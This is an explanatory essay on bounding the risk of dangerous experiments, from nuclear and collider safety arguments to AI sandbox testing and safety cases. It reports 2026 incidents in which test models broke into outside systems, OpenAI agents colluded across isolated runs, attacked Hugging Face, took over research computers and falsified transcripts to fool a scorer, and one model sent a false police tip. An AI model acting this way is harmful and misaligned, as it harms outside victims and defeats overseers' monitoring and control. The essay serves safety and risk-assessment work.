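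Such a reaction can spread only if the hot region gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists compared the energy from fusion with the energy that hot electrons radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the nuclei would react whenever they touched. They also assumed that every reaction would release a large amount of energy, all of which would stay where it was released.

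Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, above 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's statement that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures. Collisions between light and electrons would also drain more energy from such a large volume of air.

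The ratio of 1.6 is a safety margin, meaning that fusion would have to produce 60% more energy than the physicists' already extreme assumptions implied. It doesn't show how likely that is. The physicists gave no probability of catastrophe either, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In a 1959 article, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far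 too large.

### Collisions that nature has already made

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. Another fear was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

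The main argument from observation has three premises:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already caused far more collisions of this kind than the machine ever will.
2. Whatever those collisions produce behaves like whatever the machine would produce.
3. A dangerous product would have destroyed the Earth, the Moon or many stars, and they are still there.

If all three are true, the chance of disaster per collision must be tiny. Multiplying it by the number of collisions the machine will make over its lifetime gives a bound on the risk from the whole programme. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues stated their results in this form in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, for 200 billion gold collisions over ten years.

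The calculation is simplest for vacuum decay, because it would have reached us from anywhere in the observable universe. Iron nuclei have collided there at RHIC's energy about 10⁴⁷ times. Dividing the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions expected over RHIC's life by 10⁴⁷ gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, there have been about ten billion times fewer collisions, and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The rule of three would triple both bounds, which hardly matters when they are so small.

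### Whether the collisions are alike

The second premise is much harder to defend for strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues first used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface. They divided the number of lunar collisions by a million to allow for strangelets that would break up in the soil. The resulting bound depends on which collisions count as similar to RHIC's.

| Lunar collisions that count | Number after the allowance | Bound on disaster over RHIC's life |
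|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's lower energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. If a reader insists on a close match to the actual experiment, the Moon's survival puts no limit on the risk.

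*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) pointed out a more basic difference between cosmic-ray and collider collisions. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet in it would almost certainly break up. At RHIC, two beams collide head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest, in which case it would survive.

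Dar and colleagues counted the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide nearly head-on. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually consume a star, causing an explosion like a supernova. If each collision had a chance p of making a strangelet, about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets would end up in an average star. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and they assumed that strangelets could cause no more than half of them, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. With 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's risk is then below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

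This bound fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star can form. One made at RHIC could still start absorbing matter, but those made in space would decay harmlessly. The Moon argument still works, since a strangelet on the Moon would have had time to react. But if strangelets decay this way and also form only at rest, neither the Moon nor the stars provides a bound.

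Jaffe and colleagues accepted this, but they thought that these assumptions departed too far from the laws of physics and that a determined pessimist could defeat any bound in the same way. They relied mainly on theory. From earlier experiments, they estimated that each extra proton or neutron divides the chance of forming a strangelet by about 50, and each strange quark divides it by about 5, so a typical dangerous strangelet would form once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. They also noted that finding a hole in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make strangelets any more likely. The two careful groups disagreed about how unfavourable a worst case should be, which is partly a matter of judgement.

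A bound for one machine may also be too weak for the next. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the lead-nuclei collisions planned at the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because sufficiently energetic cosmic rays are much rarer. The yearly bound would rise to about 1 in 10,000. They suggested finding better observational limits or relying more on theory before those experiments.

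### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Another fear was that proton collisions in the LHC, at the European laboratory CERN, could make microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe.

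As with strangelets, black holes made in a collider would tend to move more slowly than those made by cosmic rays. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth whatever its initial speed, so the Earth's survival is good evidence against danger from charged ones. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass through the Earth.

Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost instantly, but *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) works out what would happen if they were stable and neutral. The outcome depends on a crossover distance, beyond which gravity follows its familiar law.

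- If the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to do damage before the Sun dies.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs. These stars are dense enough to stop neutral black holes, yet many are over a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance. Giddings and Mangano made the least favourable assumption in each case, which was the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but their paper, like the 1946 report, gives no probability.

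### Only survivors can look back

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, anyone able to consider the question would still live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that we therefore can't infer safety from our own survival. The Moon's survival has the same problem as evidence if the Moon's destruction would also have destroyed the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that RHIC had run for five years before anyone corrected this flaw in its safety argument.

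Other stars and their planets don't have this problem, because they could have been destroyed without affecting us. But they can't help with vacuum decay, because we would never see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the age of the universe when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before it had destroyed their part of space. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than about once per billion years. Assuming accelerators are at least a thousand times less dangerous than nature, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year.

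Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of the Earth's formation is usually not evidence of how often catastrophes happen. If planets face a constant danger after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of surviving their first five billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only if a catastrophe would also prevent planets from forming afterwards. This assumption is false for strangelets and asteroids, but it seems reasonable for vacuum decay, the case for which they most needed it.

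His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven analysis shows only that accelerators are ten times less dangerous than nature, rather than a thousand times. The bound then rises to 1 in 10 billion per year, even if the rest of the argument is right.

### How small a bound has to be

Dar and colleagues said their result meant it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over that period would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. Kent pointed out that the bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in the series, and rules out only a high probability of doing so early on.

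Kent also objected that the bound was too weak even for ten years. Multiplying 2 in 100 million by the world's population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. He thought that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The phrase was removed after Kent criticised it.

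Kent compared the risk against British rules for nuclear waste, under which a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaling this to 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He argued that the limit might have to be 10⁻²² or lower if future generations count too.

Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, called the multiplication by world population "absurd". The strongest reason to resist it is that a bound is not an estimate, and the true risk may be zero. Kent agreed and said that current theory implies this, but he objected to the claim that the bound was reassuring by itself. Anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were exactly that high.

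### Including the chance of a mistake

A bound as low as 10⁻¹⁵ raises a different problem, because people make mistakes far more often than that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one. These cases can't both occur, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of the second multiplied by the chance of the first given the second. Therefore

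P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), because its calculation assumes that its own reasoning is correct.

Ord and colleagues take a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

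0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in its argument. A much lower estimate would barely change this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. With the same chance of a flaw and the same chance of a catastrophe given a flaw, the total would still be about one in a million.

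A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals attract. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a total of about 0.3%. Errors can be in the calculation, the model of the situation or the underlying theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

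The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety argument leave its conclusion true. If Dar and colleagues had miscounted supernovae, for instance, a catastrophe would still require strangelets to exist, be stable, carry a negative charge and form at RHIC. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is therefore an illustration, and the real figure could be far lower.

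Ord and colleagues accept that their numbers are illustrative, but they think a low figure needs its own justification. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% for a population of 6.5 billion. They consider it overconfident to assume this without a substantive argument.

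Critics worry that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider differs because people have described ways it could cause a disaster. The formula also applies to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion is correct, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

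### A second argument for the same conclusion

A laboratory can reduce the chance of a decisive flaw by giving a second argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is a one in a million chance that both are flawed. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion.

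But two arguments, like two safeguards, can fail from a common cause. Kent warns of this for colliders, where the bounds from the Moon and the stars still rely on theory. An error in the theory of strangelets could therefore make both bounds wrong.

A second safety argument is most useful if it still holds when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano first argue that black holes evaporate. If that is wrong, black holes would probably also keep their electric charge, because similar quantum principles explain evaporation and the loss of charge. Charged black holes would have stopped in the Earth long ago without harming it. The conclusion depends on the argument from dense stars only if black holes are somehow both stable and neutral. Ord and colleagues praise this structure and recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to show that the experiment is dangerous.

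### Counting a flaw once or every time

The effect of a possible flaw in an argument depends on how many experiments in the series rely on it. If each experiment has its own independent argument, each adds a new chance of error. If they all share one argument, just as they might share a faulty sandbox, it is either sound or flawed for all of them.

The cumulative risk also depends on what the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe means when the argument is flawed. It may apply anew to each run, like the chance that an agent finds a hole in a fence. It may instead reflect our ignorance of a fixed fact, such as whether dangerous strangelets form easily, in which case the first run would show whether they do. The table shows the risk from flawed arguments alone, using Ord and colleagues' figures.

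| Experiments | A separate argument for each | One argument, fresh chance on each run | One argument, first run settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

If all the experiments in a series rely on the same argument, the risk from a flaw in it cannot exceed the chance that the flaw exists, here 0.1%, however long the series continues. A laboratory could therefore deduct 0.1 percentage points from its risk budget once, when it adopts the argument, and then count only the risk each experiment would carry if the argument were sound. If a new model or sandbox requires a new argument, the laboratory should make another deduction for the chance that the new argument is flawed.

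### Whether AI has its own cosmic rays

The closest AI equivalent to cosmic rays is ordinary use of a released model. Suppose people have used a model a billion times, with certain tools, without a particular kind of accident. If the uses are independent and a laboratory's next 10,000 runs are like them, the rule of three bounds the total risk of such an accident in those runs at 0.003%. The laboratory would get this evidence without running hazardous tests of its own.

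For the experiments that matter most, each premise is doubtful. An unreleased model has no history of public use, and a test with the safeguards off doesn't resemble use with them on. An agent's damage can also go unnoticed, unlike the loss of the Moon. Human hackers are another possible comparison, since they attack computers constantly and society has survived. This may be reassuring about an agent that does only what a moderately skilled hacker can do, but it is little evidence about the risk from a thousand agents working together, or from an agent that finds flaws no human has found.

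The comparison weakens as models become more capable, just as more powerful colliders have fewer natural equivalents. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds don't cover disasters that only new technology makes possible. Observer selection also limits how much reassurance we can take from the fact that no AI has yet caused human extinction, although it doesn't affect evidence from smaller accidents that leave witnesses.

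The argument-error formula matters less if the estimated risk is already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Adding 1 in a million to an estimate of 1 in 100 would not change any decision. The formula becomes important when a laboratory claims that an experiment is practically incapable of causing harm.

For example, a laboratory might argue that a model on an isolated computer can't damage an outside server during a test. If the argument is sound, the risk is zero. But suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody left a wireless card in the computer, and a 1 in 100 chance that the model would then do damage. The risk is then 1 in 10,000, and the laboratory could reduce it more by opening the case to check for a card than by refining its argument about the model.

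## Malfunctions: failed safeguards and runs that affect each other

The isolated computer with a forgotten wireless card is a malfunction scenario, because the experimental setup itself has failed. In 2026, several AI developers found failures in their own setups, and we can use their reports to compare a risk calculation's assumptions with real events.

### Why a bound has to cover a failed setup

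Suppose a laboratory tests a model's hacking skill in a sandbox. It calculates that, if the sandbox works, each run has a 1 in a million chance of damaging an outside computer. But in 1 run in 1,000, somebody has left the sandbox connected to the internet, and the model then does damage half the time. The risk per run is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the laboratory's figure.

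A model can often do damage without harmful aims. In a hacking test, its task is to break into other machines, so an obedient model becomes dangerous as soon as it can reach real ones. An assessor who asks only whether the model itself is dangerous will miss this case. The bound has to include the risk from a broken setup even when the model is well behaved, in addition to the risk from a dangerous model in a working setup.

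### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing firm, left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no connection. Three models then broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour.

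Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. The newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models do less harm when a setup fails.

The company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six led to a breach, and four of those hit the same organisation. The six incidents in the Lebanese news item were these runs. The rate was 1 in 23,501 per run, or 1 in 47,002 if each organisation counts once. The second figure is the better basis for a confidence interval, because the four runs shared a scenario whose fictional target had the same name as a real website. For three independent incidents, the 95% interval is about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

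Neither figure measures how dangerous a misconfigured run is, because the sandbox may have worked in many of the 141,006 runs. If, for illustration, only 1,000 of them had an open connection, the breach rate among those runs would be 6 in 1,000. A laboratory would need that higher rate to decide how urgently to look for open connections.

### Agents that found one another

OpenAI's July incident contradicted a different assumption, that the runs were separate. On 8 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had made contact and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood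 Research, two AI safety organisations, and took no payment from OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test data to a public page. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

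A calculation that treated these runs as separate would have been badly wrong. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents after testing 3,000 others in complete isolation and seeing no attacks (both numbers are invented). By the rule of three, it could have said with 95% confidence that each agent had less than a 0.1% chance of attacking. It would then have expected at most 20 attackers among the 20,000, but there were about 700.

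The isolated tests could have been perfectly accurate about agents acting alone. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. After the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the shared message board quickly joined in. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others.

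Impossible tasks may also explain some of the clustering. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks may have been more likely to look for outside help in any case. This also contradicts independence, but it suggests an easier precaution, which is to remove impossible tasks or reward an agent for reporting that it can't finish.

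Treating the whole batch as one experiment is more accurate. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a channel that the others can use. The chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Dividing the agents into groups with separate computers and software doesn't change this chance, but it limits how many agents each channel can reach.

| Groups | Chance of at least one channel | Most agents that one channel can reach | Average number of agents with access to a channel |
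|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 20,000 | 86% | 20,000 | 17,300 |
| 10 groups of 2,000 | 86% | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 100 groups of 200 | 86% | 200 | 400 |

Small groups also make it less likely that a channel connects agents with complementary skills. But they help only if the groups are separate from each other, including over time, and the British institute's runs were not.

The 1 in 10,000 figure may not stay constant either. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. An estimate from the start of that run would have been too low by the end.

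### One contractor and several developers

Tom's Guide reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular also gave a Meta model internet access. The News reports that another misconfiguration at the firm let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar mentions a breach in May by Google's Gemini. If Irregular ran that test too, four developers would have had a failure involving the same firm.

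A shared contractor is a possible common cause, but a firm that tests models for many developers will appear in many incident reports even if it is no more careless than its competitors. The failures also differed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment in July, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together despite their differences. Checking the connection before each run could have prevented the kind of failure Anthropic had, but perhaps not the kind OpenAI had.

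Because the developers share a contractor, one developer's accident is evidence about the others' risk. Suppose each developer estimates a 1% chance of an open connection in its tests, and half of the contractor's mistakes affect all its clients. When one developer finds an open connection, the others should raise their estimates to about 50% and stop testing until they have checked. They can do this only if somebody tells them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its hacking tests.

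A May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A developer could require its contractor to report any fault immediately to every client whose tests might have the same fault.

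### Records that looked clean

Developers discovered many of these failures late. The figures for the last two incidents in the table come from the opinion piece in TechRadar.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified or confirmed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | About 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three breaches | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
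| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | Late September | 72 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches an outside system | May | About September | About 4 months |

The victims often didn't know about the intrusions either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. Hugging Face did notice, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that the company had already done so.

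Earlier warnings had not reached the right people. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another during training on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. One internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize the messages were significant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A laboratory that had counted these precursors against its risk estimates would have had reason to stop weeks earlier.

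A clean record is less reliable as evidence of low risk when breaches are discovered late. Before 23 July, Anthropic knew of no breach in the 141,006 runs. Applying the rule of three to that record would have put the risk below 1 in 47,000 per run with 95% confidence. Anthropic later found six affected runs, a rate of 1 in 23,501, which is twice that bound. Counting those runs raises the upper bound to about 1 in 11,900, even if the six were independent.

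A laboratory can correct for this in two ways. The first is to exclude runs too recent for an accident to have come to light. Suppose the laboratory performs 1,000 runs a week, has 30,000 runs without a known accident, and has found that accidents can take 16 weeks to surface. Only the oldest 14,000 runs then count as clean, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

The other correction is for undetected accidents. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of accidents, n runs without a known accident bound the chance of a *detected* accident at 3/n and the chance of any accident at 3/(nd). Monitoring that catches one accident in five therefore makes the bound five times as large. The laboratory can estimate d by staging accidents.

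The logs also need protection from the agents. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Records kept by the network or the outside system are better evidence because the agent doesn't write them.

A late discovery can also change the estimate of how much of a risk budget past runs used. Suppose a laboratory has a risk limit of 1% a year and has performed 500 runs at an estimated 1 in 100,000 each, using 0.5%. It then learns that a faulty setting raised the risk of every run to 1 in 5,000. The runs therefore used 10%, ten times the annual limit, whether or not any of them caused harm. If none did, a laboratory that counted only known accidents would miss the overrun.

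### When to stop

The risk calculation should include the time it takes to notice a fault, because the laboratory keeps starting new runs until then. If the fault gives each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident and the laboratory starts 200 runs a day, the expected number of accidents is 0.02 if it stops after one day and 2 if it stops after 100. Halving the delay therefore reduces the expected number of accidents as much as halving the chance of an accident in each run.

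An aggregate limit needs a stopping rule, written before the series starts. Stopping when the risk budget runs out fails if the risk estimates are wrong, so a second rule can be to stop when precursors, such as sandbox escapes, occur much more often than the estimates predicted. Suppose a laboratory expects one sandbox escape in 10,000 runs and sees two in the first 500. If its estimate were right and the runs independent, the chance of two or more escapes would be about 1 in 830. The laboratory should stop, even if the escapes did no damage, because its estimate is probably wrong.

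Stopping after a single escape would be more cautious. A laboratory with a correct estimate would have about a 5% chance of stopping needlessly within those 500 runs. That chance is worth accepting if the next escape could be catastrophic, but it may be too high for an event that usually does no harm. The stop should cover every experiment that might share the fault, including those run by a contractor or another team.

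OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. A limit on cumulative risk could put a number on "unacceptable" before OpenAI has to make that decision.

### When to restart

If a developer repairs only the faults it has found before restarting, the same failures can recur, as happened at OpenAI in July. Its agents overloaded a shared internal service on 4 July, and the company opened a security incident the next day. It closed one known route, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and contact with one another, and two days later they had working Hugging Face passwords.

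OpenAI said that, after the attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to hold back its largest training run until smaller ones had provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

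Starting with few agents limits the harm from a remaining fault, but small runs are weak evidence about faults that are likely to appear only with many agents. In the earlier example, a single group of 200 agents has only a 2% chance of opening a channel, compared with 86% for 20,000. The laboratory could increase the number of agents in stages and stop again at the first unexpected contact.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune, this was 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started on 20 September. NDTV dates the model's escape to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI took 18 days to pause training.

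During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access during frontier training. It reports finding no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

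METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several more weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but neither had verified this. The public case for the restart therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own checks.

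Finding and fixing flaws makes a system safer, but the number found doesn't show how many remain. Two teams searching separately can provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team has then found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, so it is better used to justify delaying a restart than to approve one.

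The searches are also experiments. A team of agents that tries to escape may succeed, so the risk of running it must count toward the same risk budget as the runs it is meant to protect.

### What the UN panel and the American agencies advise

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments and companies, but makes no recommendations. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This supports sharing incident reports between developers, since a fault that looks like an isolated mistake to each of them may be common to all.

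The brief also describes four safeguards failing in the same incident: network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes this list. The panel concludes that developers should combine several layers. But since all four failed together, an assessor would need strong evidence before treating their failures as independent.

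The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel defines a severe loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

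The American guidance of 16 October is more practical. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. According to National Law Review, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and design their controls accordingly. A developer that followed this advice would routinely plan for the malfunction scenario.

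The Vanguard USA describes the main steps:

- Before a run, limit the agent's access to what its task requires, allow connections only to approved addresses, and have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls. AI systems should do this only where an action outside their task couldn't harm critical systems.
- During a run, watch for agents outside their permitted area, for instance by placing decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.
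- Have a policy for shutting agents down after unintended activity, a failed control, or an outage of the monitoring or tampering with it.
- After a shutdown, preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires. Before restarting, check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work.
- Report control incidents and near misses to the government, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

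Shutting down when monitoring fails is especially useful for an aggregate limit, because unmonitored runs add risk and can't count toward a clean record. The checks before a restart are necessary but not sufficient, since all the listed mechanisms could work while another kind of fault remained. The developer would also have to explain why the original failure won't recur.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents. TechRadar objects that none of the outside victims in 2026 was training or testing agents when it was hit, and reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

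## Safety cases for a series of experiments

A developer that wants to restart its experiments after a malfunction has to persuade somebody that the repaired setup is safe enough. In several older industries, a company would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how AI developers could do the same. For a series of experiments, the safety case also has to combine the risk estimates, worst-case bounds and malfunction scenarios into one total that someone can compare with the aggregate limit.

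### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a laboratory claims that no agent in a certain test can reach the internet, and its evidence is a log of 500 failed connection attempts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the attempts covered every route out of the machine and that nobody has changed the settings since. Without that reasoning, a reviewer couldn't tell whether all 500 attempts used the same blocked route.

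Most claims worth making are too broad to test directly, so safety case writers divide them into narrower and narrower claims until they have evidence for each one at the bottom. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. It criticises one AI template for putting test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

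Buhl and colleagues also require an objective, such as a maximum probability of a stated harm, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the case convincingly shows otherwise.

The older way to assure safety is to follow fixed rules. A laboratory could obey a rule against connecting a test machine directly to the internet and still have an accident, because an agent might take over a second machine that is connected. In a safety case, the laboratory would have to argue that an accident is unlikely enough by any route.

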